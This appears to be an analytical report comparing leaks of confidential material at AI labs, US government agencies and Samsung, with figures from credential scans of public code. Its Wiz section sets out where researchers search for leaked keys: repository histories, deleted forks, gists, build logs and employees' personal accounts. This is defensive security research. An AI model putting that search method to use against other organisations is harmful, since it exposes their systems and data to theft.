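Federal prosecutors describe a search of this kind in their case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged in October 2026 with planting the recorder at OpenAI. According to a court filing cited by AsiaOne, Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and work out which executives were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Such a tool saves staff hours of asking around, because they don't need to know which folder holds the answer or who wrote it. It also lets a dishonest employee gather information just as quickly, without having to ask colleagues awkward questions about executives' travel.

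The US Department of Justice alleges that the device was installed in the room about 28 September and found on 30 September, and that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there. The device was allegedly wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that OpenAI described it as sophisticated and built to evade detection, and claimed to have evidence that Alfozan planned to place others.

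The first announcement of the charge did not tie the recorder to any government. In later filings, prosecutors alleged Alfozan was in "frequent communication" with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture. They also said a Saudi military official paid for the one-way ticket Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country the day after his arrest. Prosecutors have not explained why he wanted the recordings.

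His lawyers answered that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a paternity leave of about two months in Saudi Arabia. They also cited his 15 years in the United States and a citizenship interview due the following month. These arguments address whether he would flee and do not explain the security footage. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and not with espionage or stealing trade secrets. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a court later released him on a $1 million bond and that prosecutors were due to ask a judge on 3 December to return him to custody.

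If the allegations are true, this was deliberate theft, and the tool only made it easier to prepare. Prosecutors describe searches about travel and meetings, so the case is not evidence that anyone used the tool to gather research methods. The searches are also evidence against him, presumably because some system recorded them.

### Three researchers and an outside evaluator

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for conduct that is much harder to classify than the use of a hidden recorder, which is clearly not a shortcut. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a hack involving Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

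The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. It reported that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety organisation, according to the summary in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). OpenAI was less specific, saying an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company later defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

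OpenAI has not disclosed its detailed reasons for the dismissals. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak, however, said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

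In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within the working norms of the time. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that the company was still working out its internal policies, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies then in place. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which required talking to outsiders. By their account, he kept his managers informed, believed that senior people supported the work, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

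All three fired OpenAI employees deny being the source of an article in The Information about an OpenAI model that was supposedly harder to monitor. They argue the article damaged their efforts, which is plausible but can't be checked from outside. According to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, they also believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, but the company disputes this.

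The disagreement over Korbak is about whether there was a rule and what it required. OpenAI refers to "established" procedures, while the researchers say the procedures were not yet settled. Both could be partly right. OpenAI surely had a general policy on confidential information, but it may have had no specific guidance on what to tell an auditor about a new kind of event. Auditors need to see confidential material to do their job, so the fact that Korbak shared some with METR would not by itself show whether he leaked it or was helping with an audit. The terms agreed with METR, his messages and any instructions from his managers would settle most of the disagreement.

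Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had delegated the account to her for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. Her mail program combined the two inboxes without showing which one a message belonged to. She opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

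If that is what happened, the problem was a permission granted for convenience and never withdrawn, which is common in offices. Neither side has publicly claimed that the email went outside the company, so on her account this was an internal mistake, not a leak. But OpenAI alleges a pattern, and an innocent explanation for one email doesn't rule out other conduct that the company hasn't described.

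The letter is the more useful account because it is specific. Its recipients could check whether Wang reported the email when she says she did, and a false claim would be embarrassing. But the people who wrote it were defending their reputations and chose which facts to include. OpenAI's vagueness is weak evidence either way, since employers often avoid discussing individual staff for legal reasons.

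Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so more outsiders will have legitimate reasons to hear confidential information. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with these outsiders.

### Aschenbrenner's shared document

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 involved a similar question. The Information reported that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. McKay writes in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers for Alleged Leaking* that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. The Decoder wrote at the time that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

 

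Aschenbrenner described his dismissal from OpenAI in a podcast interview in about June 2024, which the blogger thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. By his account, after a major security incident he sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its weights and algorithmic secrets against espionage, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning for it. When OpenAI later dismissed him, the main official reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. He said that he had removed the confidential parts before sharing it. When he asked what confidential information remained, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, a timescale he considered already public. He also said that OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason he was being dismissed rather than warned again.

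OpenAI had not answered these claims when thezvi wrote. In July 2024 a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure. That contradicts his account of the company's motive but does not settle whether the document contained anything secret.

Aschenbrenner and Balesni both relied on the person sharing a document to decide what was sensitive and cut it out. This is sensible, and probably common, but it works only if the employee and the company agree on what counts as a secret. A researcher who has discussed a planned date for months may consider it common knowledge, while an executive considers it strategy. In a comment that thezvi reproduced, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI described an unwritten bargain at the labs in which staff were free to discuss AI risk in public and the one red line was sharing confidential information. Both dismissals,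 however, arose from disagreement about what was confidential.

The dispute also affects Aschenbrenner's value as a witness. He had a grievance by the time he published his claims about lax security. But if he wrote the memo when he says he did, he held those views before OpenAI dismissed him.

### Work files in personal accounts

Motive is a bigger question in trade secret lawsuits, because an employee who moves to a rival may have taken files on purpose or simply never deleted them. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he took secrets about Grok to bring to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI claims in its complaint that Li resigned three days after selling about $7 million of company stock, and that he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen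 secrets and tried to conceal it. These are one party's claims, but if the admission is genuine, Li did not take the secrets out of habit.

Apple's suit against OpenAI is less clear-cut. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, July 2026) covers Apple's allegations that two former employees opened internal files after they had left, and that OpenAI used hiring to learn a competitor's secrets. OpenAI has hired roughly 400 people from Apple for its hardware project. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight*, OpenAI replied that California law lets staff move freely between rivals, and that Apple itself encourages employees to use personal iCloud accounts for work documents.

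If OpenAI is right about iCloud, the practice would explain how former employees could still have Apple's files without having taken them. A cloud service copies files to each device on the account, and the copies can stay there after the employee returns the work laptop. The practice would not explain why someone opened the files after leaving Apple, or what they did next.

Possessing an employer's files is, on its own, weak evidence of theft. The evidence is stronger if the person began copying shortly before resigning, or chose files that suit the next job better than the current one. Concealment is stronger evidence still, because someone who was merely careless has nothing to hide. Years of routine syncing that the employer tolerated are evidence against theft, and so is deleting the files promptly when the employer asks.

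The table classifies the disputed cases under each side's account. For the dismissals, it uses the reasons that the former employees say OpenAI gave or that their letter addresses.

| Dispute | If the accuser is right | If the accused is right |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's document, 2024 | Well-meant informal sharing | No leak |
| Korbak's contact with METR, 2026 | Well-meant informal sharing, or a workaround if he knew of a rule against it | Authorised work |
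| Balesni's contact with other companies, 2026 | Well-meant informal sharing, or a workaround | Authorised work |
| Wang's access to an executive's email, 2026 | Misuse of access inside the company | Internal slip, no leak |
| Former Apple employees' files, 2026 | Theft | Leftover files from a practice the employer encouraged |

Depending on whom one believes in each dispute, between zero and four of these five cases are convenience leaks in the broad sense. The cases of Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni were either convenience leaks or not leaks at all. Apple's former employees either committed theft or followed a careless habit that their employer may have taught them.

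## Leaks through convenience in governments and other companies

Official reports, court records and one piece of investigative journalism show that some people who handle classified information for the US government take shortcuts despite strict rules. The government vets them, trains them and has them sign non-disclosure agreements, and they can go to prison for taking a document home. A lab has weaker means of control and can usually do no worse to a careless employee than dismiss or sue them. Four of the best-documented cases come from the US government, and a fifth comes from Samsung, whose engineers handle valuable commercial secrets as a lab's engineers do.

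### An NSA developer who worked at home

In April 2006 Nghia Hoang Pho became a developer in Tailored Access Operations, a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that collects intelligence from foreign computers and networks. He could legally do this work only on the agency's own systems, but from 2010 to March 2015 he took home paper and digital files, some of them Top Secret, and kept them in several places around his house in Maryland. According to Associated Press' *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018), he told the court that he had wanted to work from home and earn a promotion as he neared retirement.

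He knew this was forbidden. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, noted in *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison* that he had received training on storing classified material and had signed numerous non-disclosure agreements. Prosecutors said his actions compromised some of the country's most closely held types of intelligence and forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives.

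Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) reports that Russian state-sponsored hackers stole NSA hacking tools from Pho's personal computer, which they breached on 4 October 2014 after he installed what appeared to be a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. The prosecutors' announcement mentions neither Russia nor a theft. The NSA's decision to abandon projects is consistent with this report, but an agency might also abandon projects as a precaution.

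The charge carried up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors agreed not to seek more than eight, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former NSA employee gets 66 months in prison for keeping classified information* (2018). The evidence for Pho's motive is mainly his own statement at a hearing, where he had every reason to claim an innocent motive. But he pleaded guilty only to keeping the material, not to passing it to anyone. If he told the truth, he kept it as a workaround, and if Dark Reading is right, doing so also made an outside attack possible. Prosecutors described what the agency lost but did not describe any change in how its developers could work.

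### Nuclear security on flashcard apps

US troops who guard nuclear weapons in Europe have to memorize long, detailed security procedures. To make this easier, some of them put the procedures into flashcard apps such as Chegg Prep, Quizlet and Cram, where anyone on the internet could read them. The investigative journalism group Bellingcat revealed this in *US Soldiers Expose Nuclear Weapons Secrets Via Flashcard Apps* (2021). Bellingcat's Foeke Postma found the cards by searching for terms that the public already associated with nuclear weapons.

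Courthouse News reported that he found cards from all six European bases thought to store the weapons. One set of 70 cards, titled "Study!", identified the exact shelters that held the weapons at Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands. Other cards gave camera positions, patrol schedules, the features of security badges and the duress words guards use to signal that someone is threatening them. One person had noted more than 100 things to remember, including where to find the modems that connected the vaults to their monitoring station.

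*When We Leaked Nuclear Secrets on a Free App*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, dates the exposure from 2013 to 2021. The cards came down only after Bellingcat asked NATO and the US military for comment. At least one user had studied a set as recently as April 2021, the month before Bellingcat published its article.

The apps were shadow IT, but the troops may not have been deliberately working around the rules. A guard memorising a duress word has no reason to want strangers to read it, and both Bellingcat and NTI call the exposure inadvertent. It still counts as a loss, because journalists got access to the cards. Nobody has shown that a hostile government read them, but over eight years one could have found them with the same searches.

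### Private email at the State Department

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Office of the Secretary* (2016) examines email use under five secretaries of state and describes the flaws in the official tools in unusual detail. When Colin Powell took office in 2001, the department's email system could reach only its own staff. Powell had technicians install a private line in his office, connected a laptop to it and used a personal account to write to foreign ministers, ambassadors and his own aides.

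During Powell's term the State Department introduced OpenNet, a network that gave staff internet access and outside email at their desks. This removed his reason for using a personal account, but the habit persisted. Investigators searched the mailboxes of senior aides to Powell and his successor, Condoleezza Rice, and found that more than 90 employees had sometimes used personal email for work. In June 2011 a former director of policy planning wrote to Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, that the department's technology was "so antiquated that NO ONE uses a State-issued laptop". The former director added that even high officials routinely used their home accounts to get work done quickly.

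Clinton herself relied on a personal account throughout her term, from 2009 to 2013, and kept it on a private server in her New York home. She had used a personal email system as a senator and presidential candidate. The department tried to give her a secure smartphone in early 2009 but failed. A senior official also supported giving her a separate computer to check her email at her desk, but nobody set one up. Poor official tools only partly explain her choice. Investigators found no evidence that she ever asked for approval to use the server. The officials responsible for security said they would have refused, but would have tried to find her an approved system that met her needs.

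The department usually refused when staff asked for other tools. It blocked the file-sharing service Dropbox on its network from 2011, and in 2012 it turned down a request to use an internet conferencing service. Meanwhile, its security office warned that hackers were increasingly attacking officials' personal email accounts. On 28 June 2011 the department sent a cable under Clinton's name to all its diplomatic posts, advising staff to avoid doing official business from such accounts.

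The known facts suggest that Clinton's server left information exposed, but it is uncertain whether any secrets got out. Her messages regularly included information marked "sensitive but unclassified". The inspector general's review did not cover the server's security. The FBI, which investigated separately, said in July 2016 that it had found no direct evidence of a successful hack, but that it would have been unlikely to see any.

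Many people inside the department knew something about these arrangements. Powell's chief information officer knew about his account, and many senior officials wrote to Clinton at her private address, though they said they did not know how much she used it. The National Archives, which oversees federal records, learned of her practice from news reports in March 2015.

That year the department told staff to use personal accounts only in exceptional circumstances. The State Department Office of Inspector General then made eight recommendations, including more frequent guidance and administrative penalties for people who broke the rules, and the department accepted them all. A review in *The American Archivist*, also titled *Office of the Secretary* (2017), treated the findings as an indictment of archival practice more than of the department's senior management.

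### Attack times in a Signal chat

In March 2025, the US national security adviser, Michael Waltz, set up a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, to coordinate the government's work on strikes against Houthi forces in Yemen. Its 19 members included the vice-president, the defense secretary Pete Hegseth and, by mistake, the editor of The Atlantic. The US Department of Defense's internal watchdog later investigated Hegseth's part in the chat (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025).

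Hegseth spent the day of the strikes, 15 March, in a secure room at his home, with an aide whose job was to connect him to other officials. The watchdog concluded that he could have used the secure systems there to give the group the same updates. Other members also had classified email, since Waltz referred in the chat to documents in their classified inboxes. The official systems were probably only slightly less convenient, because a classified message can't be read until the recipient is at a secure terminal, while a Signal message reaches everyone's phone at once.

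At 11:44 that morning, Hegseth posted the times when jets, drones and missiles would launch or strike, about two to four hours before the strikes. The details matched an email that US Central Command had classified as secret. Hegseth responded that he had judged that the details didn't need to be classified, and the watchdog accepted that he had the authority to decide this. It still found that he had broken a department rule against using personal phones and unapproved apps for nonpublic information. This counts as a loss because the journalist was in the chat, although the Houthis are not known to have seen the messages.

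The Atlantic revealed the chat nine days later. Investigators asked the department for Hegseth's messages but got only some of them, because the app had automatically deleted others. Officials described several other Signal groups that Hegseth had used for official business. One official said he had posted the same attack details in a group called "Defense Team Huddle", which included people from outside the department. Investigators could not check this because Hegseth refused them access to his phone.

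Hegseth's communications staff had also built a system that let him use his personal phone from his Pentagon office, where security rules ban phones. The phone stayed outside, and a cable connected it to a screen and keyboard at his desk. Hegseth said that he wanted the system for non-official messages and that it complied with the rules. Staff removed it by late April.

### Seven earlier warnings at the Pentagon

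The inspector general's report on Hegseth made no recommendation about Signal because it treated his case as part of a department-wide problem. A companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), reviewed seven of the office's own reports from 2021 to 2024 and found that each described violations. Department rules forbid using unapproved messaging services for convenience, and leaders had repeated the rules in several memos since 2016.

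In some of the earlier cases, staff had no adequate official tool. When the department sent people home at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, some of its branches were unprepared, so staff used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops, printers and phones. Regional commands used outside services to reach foreign partners because the department's tools didn't meet their needs. At a logistics centre in Romania that moved military supplies to Ukraine, US Air Force personnel sent official information through personal devices and unapproved apps. Their command hadn't given them the right equipment or guidance on what was classified. The command has since carried out a recommendation to supply the equipment.

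Other cases had less to do with missing tools. Some staff used outside apps because they thought the apps were secure. The director of the Defense Digital Service, a technology team within the department, regularly used an unauthorised app and condoned its use by his staff. Four of his 11 subordinates told investigators there was a perception that people used it to avoid public-records laws. If that perception was correct, the motive was partly concealment, not just convenience.

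By September 2025 the department had not completed 22 of the 48 recommendations in the seven reports. The DoD Office of Inspector General added several more, including an official messaging system that is easy to use and works with foreign partners, and special training for senior leaders. The acting chief information officer agreed to both at least in part, and admitted that current tools did not fully meet the regional commands' need to message coalition partners securely. He rejected a recommendation to add the subject to annual cyber training because he considered it redundant. The inspector general answered that existing training was clearly insufficient, because staff were still breaking the rules.

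### Code and meeting notes in ChatGPT

In March 2023 Samsung's semiconductor division began allowing staff to use ChatGPT. Jeong (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, reported that three leaks followed within 20 days. According to CIO Dive, one employee wanted to fix faulty code in a program that downloaded measurement data, another wanted to improve code that identified defective equipment, and a third wanted minutes of a meeting. The third had recorded the meeting on a phone, transcribed it and pasted the transcript into ChatGPT.

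Samsung had no equivalent tool of its own and was only considering building one. Doing these jobs by hand would have taken much longer. The company had just approved the tool the staff used, so this was not shadow IT. It was a workaround if they knew they should not enter confidential material, and otherwise a slip. The text reached OpenAI's servers, but no public evidence shows that a competitor or another user saw it.

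Samsung discovered the leaks itself, according to Jeong. It first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, which is about 1,000 characters of code or 340 characters of Korean. That limit would have stopped the meeting transcript but not an API key or a short description of a method. By early May the company had banned such tools and threatened to dismiss anyone who broke its security rules. Fortune (2023) reported that Samsung described the ban as temporary.

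### Tools, seniors and discovery

| Case | Official tool | Did senior people do the same? | How long it lasted | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pho's files | Usable only at work | No evidence | Almost five years | Prosecutors did not say |
| Nuclear flashcards | Procedures that were hard to memorise | No evidence | About eight years | Journalists |
| State Department email | Very limited at first, later slow or outdated | Yes, including two secretaries of state | More than a decade | Staff knew in part; the press made it public |
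| Signal chat | Secure systems in the same room | Yes, they ran the chat | Days for this chat | A journalist whom an official had added |
| Samsung and ChatGPT | No in-house chatbot | No evidence | Under 20 days | The company |

Bad official tools explain much of this behaviour but not all of it. Powell, the personnel in Romania and the Samsung engineers all lacked something they needed, whereas Hegseth did not. Clinton falls somewhere in between, because the department served her badly at first but she never asked it to approve what she was doing. Better tools would probably have prevented some of these leaks, but people also keep using a familiar phone or account after the original reason for using it has gone.

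Both the State Department and Signal cases involved senior people with demanding schedules and few colleagues who could refuse them. The State Department, for example, required departing employees to certify that they had handed over their official documents, but did not ask secretaries of state to do so. It would be natural for junior staff to copy their leaders, and the director of the Defense Digital Service openly tolerated such shortcuts. But none of these investigations compared offices where leaders followed the rules with offices where they did not, so they can't show how much a leader's example affects staff.

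Samsung found its leaks much sooner than the US military found the flashcards, probably in part because Samsung's staff were using a tool the company had approved and was watching for misuse, while the guards had put their notes on services the military did not run. A ban on ChatGPT might reduce the number of leaks but make the remaining ones harder to detect. The comparison is only suggestive, since Samsung also had good reason to look closely in the first weeks of a new policy.

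### What the threat of prison can do

Pho took files home for almost five years, although he faced up to ten years in prison for it. His case shows that severe penalties do not stop every shortcut, even among vetted staff who understand the rules. The other cases provide less evidence about the threat of prison. The law did not forbid State Department staff to use personal email for official business if they preserved the records, although department policy restricted it. Hegseth had the authority to decide what was classified. Samsung's staff risked their jobs. The guards with flashcards may have been in as much legal danger as Pho, but a penalty cannot deter people who do not realise they are publishing anything.

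Penalties may deter most violations even though these cases occurred. Suppose that 100,000 people handle classified work for five years, and that the threat of prison cuts each person's yearly chance of taking secret files home from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The threat would reduce the number of cases from about 5,000 to about 50. The public would hear about a few of the 50 and might conclude that the threat had failed, even though it had prevented 99 percent of the cases that would otherwise have occurred. These numbers are invented, and a real estimate would require information about people who complied, which nobody collected for these cases.

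The sample is also skewed towards famous cases, which drew attention because they involved nuclear weapons, secretaries of state or a widely discussed new technology. The Pentagon's seven earlier reports are somewhat better evidence, because in several of them investigators found unapproved apps while examining something else, such as readiness for remote work. The reports suggest that the practice was not confined to a few notorious people, but they do not give a rate either.

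The DoD Office of Inspector General asked the department's intelligence and security office to measure how many staff used unapproved messaging. That office said it could not, partly for reasons of legal authority and privacy. It offered instead to add two questions to a survey planned for 2027, asking whether supervisors knew of such use and what they had done about it. The inspector general rejected this as too late and inadequate, and said that methods for measuring non-compliance already exist.

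How long the exposures lasted suggests one reason why a harsh penalty may deter less than expected. Someone who has taken files home for three years without trouble may come to think discovery is unlikely, and the severity of the sentence then matters less. Experiments that vary the punishment and the chance of detection can test this more directly than famous cases can.

### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

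Pho's situation has no close parallel at most labs today. He could not legally do his work outside a secure site, whereas OpenAI's engineers had their shared code repository and Slack. Staff with such convenient official tools have less need to take files home by other means. That could change if labs moved their most sensitive research onto isolated networks. Researchers would then face some of the same inconvenience as NSA developers, without the threat of prison that most of those developers presumably take seriously.

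Samsung looks more like a lab, because its engineers work under commercial pressure and dismissal is the main threat they face. But a leak like Samsung's is less likely at a company that makes its own chatbot, since an OpenAI engineer who pastes code into ChatGPT is sending it to their own employer. The risk is greater when staff prefer a rival's model for some task, or use a start-up's tool that passes text on to another company.

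Labs are most like these governments in their dealings with outsiders. Powell wanted to write to foreign ministers, the regional commands needed to reach foreign partners, and the Signal group included officials from several agencies. Official systems tend to work worst for this kind of contact, because they serve the organisation's own staff and outsiders may not have access. Labs now deal in similar ways with auditors, government testers and safety researchers at other companies. OpenAI's dispute with Korbak was about such contact.

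## Scans of public code and records of breaches

Scans of public code check many companies or repositories in the same way, so they come closer to measuring a leak rate than a list of famous cases does. Collections of breach records cover even more organisations, but they mostly cover losses rather than the exposures that scans find.

### Credentials at the Forbes AI 50

In November 2025 Wiz, the security firm that had found Microsoft's open storage account, published its *Exposure Report*. Its researchers searched GitHub for credentials belonging to the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies that includes Anthropic. After excluding the few companies with no presence on GitHub, they found that 65 percent had leaked at least one verified credential. Scanning firms normally call a credential verified when they have tested it and it works. Wiz does not give the number of companies,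 but 65 percent of slightly fewer than 50 is about 30.

An ordinary scan reads the current files in a company's official repositories. The researchers assumed that GitHub and other security firms had already done that, so they looked in less obvious places. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project, so a key that a developer deletes stays in the project's history. The researchers read those histories in full. They also searched deleted forks, whose contents can remain reachable, the logs of automated builds, and "gists", which are short pieces of code that developers post outside any repository.

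They then looked for each company's staff, starting with the people GitHub listed publicly as members. To these they added possible members: followers of the company's page, accounts that mentioned its name, contributors to its code, and matching users on Hugging Face and npm. They checked which of these people belonged to the company and searched those people's public repositories and gists too. They also looked for types of credential that common scanners often miss, such as keys for Weights & Biases, which many AI developers use to record training runs.

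The most serious find was a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork, which gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company that Wiz did not name. Employees of the same company had also leaked Weights & Biases keys that exposed the training data for many private models. If the token allowed downloads, anyone who found it could have copied the weights of all those models. Their value is unknown, since a company may store hundreds of discarded experiments alongside the few models it sells.

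At LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, the researchers found keys with permission to manage the company's account on its own monitoring service. They also found a high-tier key at the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, stored in plain text in a settings file.

One company had leaked a credential even though it had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. The credential was therefore almost certainly in something an individual had posted, such as a personal repository or gist. If that person was using their personal account for work without approval, this would be a convenience leak in the narrow sense. Wiz doesn't report how many of the other leaks came from personal accounts, which would be the most useful figure for understanding shadow IT at these companies.

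Another company had 60 public repositories and 28 members, but the researchers found no leaks. Wiz thought the company probably managed its credentials well. One example is not much evidence, and the company may have been lucky, but it shows that a large public presence does not always lead to a leak.

The 65 percent figure covers everything the companies and their staff had ever left on GitHub, so it is not an annual rate. One working key was enough for a company to be counted, however little it gave access to. But the figure probably omits companies that had leaked credentials and cancelled them before the scan. Most companies on the list are not frontier labs. The list includes the workplace-search company Glean, for example, but not Google DeepMind, which belongs to a public company.

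Almost half of the researchers' warnings either never reached the company or got no reply, often because the company had no official channel for them. LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly. A company that cannot receive a warning may leave a leaked key active for months, as xAI did when the alert went only to the employee who had leaked the key.

### Nearly 29 million new credentials in a year

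GitGuardian, the firm that flagged both xAI keys, scans all of public GitHub instead of a list of companies. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new credentials in public commits (saved sets of changes to a project) during 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. Developers made about 1.94 billion public commits that year, an increase of 43 percent, so credentials per commit fell by about 6 percent. The total reached a record because more programmers wrote more code, not because they were more careless.

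Most of those programmers have nothing to do with AI labs, and many of the credentials probably open little or nothing. GitGuardian doesn't say what share of the 28.65 million worked, but it does for some smaller groups. It tested 24,008 credentials from settings files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software, and 8.8 percent worked. It also found 80,000 credentials on private code servers and software stores that companies had left open to the internet, and about 12 percent of those worked. It estimates that around 10 percent of working credentials are inherently low-impact, such as those for test systems. A credential that a scanner fails to verify may still be dangerous, because scanners can't test every kind.

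The settings files show how a shortcut becomes standard practice. Popular setup guides for the protocol tell developers to put the key directly in the file, and developers then upload the file with the rest of their project. The ElevenLabs key was in such a file. A developer who follows the official instructions is not knowingly breaking a rule, so most of these leaks are slips.

Leaked credentials often keep working for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials that had leaked and worked in 2022, and more than 64 percent still worked. A year earlier the share was nearly 70 percent. The first xAI key worked for 59 days after its alert, which is short by comparison. Replacing a credential can break every program that relies on it, which gives a busy team a reason to leave it in place. The credentials that still work may be less valuable than average if owners replace their most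 important ones first.

Warning an organisation about a leak often does not help. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations about leaked private keys, which can let a thief impersonate a website. Fewer than 10 percent responded. GitGuardian eventually got the related certificates cancelled by contacting the authorities that issued them.

Developers at consulting firms were another source of leaks. GitGuardian linked 1,834 serious leaks to people at 13 such firms and noted that developers often use personal accounts to build prototypes for work. Labs that rely on contractors have the same problem, because a contractor can publish a lab's credential from an account the lab doesn't know about.

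### Commits written with Claude Code

AI coding tools can write keys into files, just as people can. In 2025, GitGuardian found leaked credentials in 3.2 percent of public commits that credited Anthropic's Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits.

The rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 credentials per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for human-only commits, and fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, about the same as for humans. GitGuardian suggested that the release of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in late September might explain the fall. If the rate began falling right after August, as the firm's account implies, the release can explain only part of the fall.

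The annual figure of 3.2 percent doesn't fit the monthly ones. December alone accounted for more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits, with a leak rate of 1.3 percent. Even if every other month had matched the August peak of 3.1 percent, the annual average would have been about 2.6 percent. The firm must have counted the two differently, and it doesn't explain how. The monthly figures imply that Claude Code commits leaked at most about twice as often as human ones over the year, and probably less.

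Commit size may explain much of the remaining gap. From April onward, Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones, so at the August peak they contained only about 1.2 times as many credentials per line. GitGuardian is inconsistent about whether this size difference had disappeared by December.

The two groups of programmers may also differ, since Claude Code attracted many people who were new to programming and might have leaked more keys with any tool. Some commits counted as human must also contain AI-written code, because a commit counts as AI-assisted only if its records credit the tool. In a blog post on the findings, GitGuardian cautioned against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", since a developer still decides what to accept and upload. The data stop in December 2025, so they don't cover the models that programmers use now.

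### Credentials in chat and tickets

Some of the best evidence of shortcuts comes from inside companies. Of the internal leaks that GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 28 percent occurred only outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and the task tracker Jira. Another 68 percent occurred only in code, and 4 percent in both. The firm rated 57 percent of the leaks outside code as critical, and 44 percent of those in code.

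GitGuardian says that staff often paste credentials into messages and tickets during urgent repairs, when a colleague needs access immediately. This is a workaround if they know they should use the company's password vault. However, the firm inferred the motive from the setting and did not ask the people involved. Because few credentials appeared in both code and chat, it also suspects that many companies have kept credentials out of code while staff still share them in chat. That would be displacement, but the small overlap can't prove it, since chat may have contained just as many credentials before the companies cleaned up their code.

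The 28 percent describes what an intruder or dishonest employee might collect. It shouldn't be added to the public total, because a credential in a private Slack channel has not yet been exposed. The figure also depends on which systems customers allow the firm to scan.

In an attack in late 2025, malicious npm packages known as Shai-Hulud 2 searched the computers they were installed on and stole any credentials they found. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of these machines and found 33,185 different credentials, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Many copies were in settings files and program caches, where they save developers from having to type or fetch a password again. More than half of the machines were automated build servers rather than personal computers.

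### What scans leave out

Scans are good evidence of exposure. They cover millions of repositories, include people who never knew they had made a mistake, and find exposed credentials that no journalist would report. They can't show whether the developer was hurried, ignorant or knowingly breaking a rule. People scanning from outside also usually can't tell whether anyone else found the credential first.

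These scans also mostly miss algorithmic secrets and weights. A key has a recognisable format, but a training method written in plain English looks like any other text, and software can't search a conversation at a conference. Large weight files are rarely stored in code repositories, so a scanner is more likely to find a credential that gives access to them than the files themselves.

Both scanning firms sell tools that detect leaked credentials, so they benefit when companies worry about leaks. That is more reason to question what they emphasize than what they counted. A headline about 65 percent of companies draws attention even if some of the keys opened only test accounts. But both firms also published findings that make the problem look less severe, including the company with 60 clean repositories and the fall in Claude Code's leak rate.

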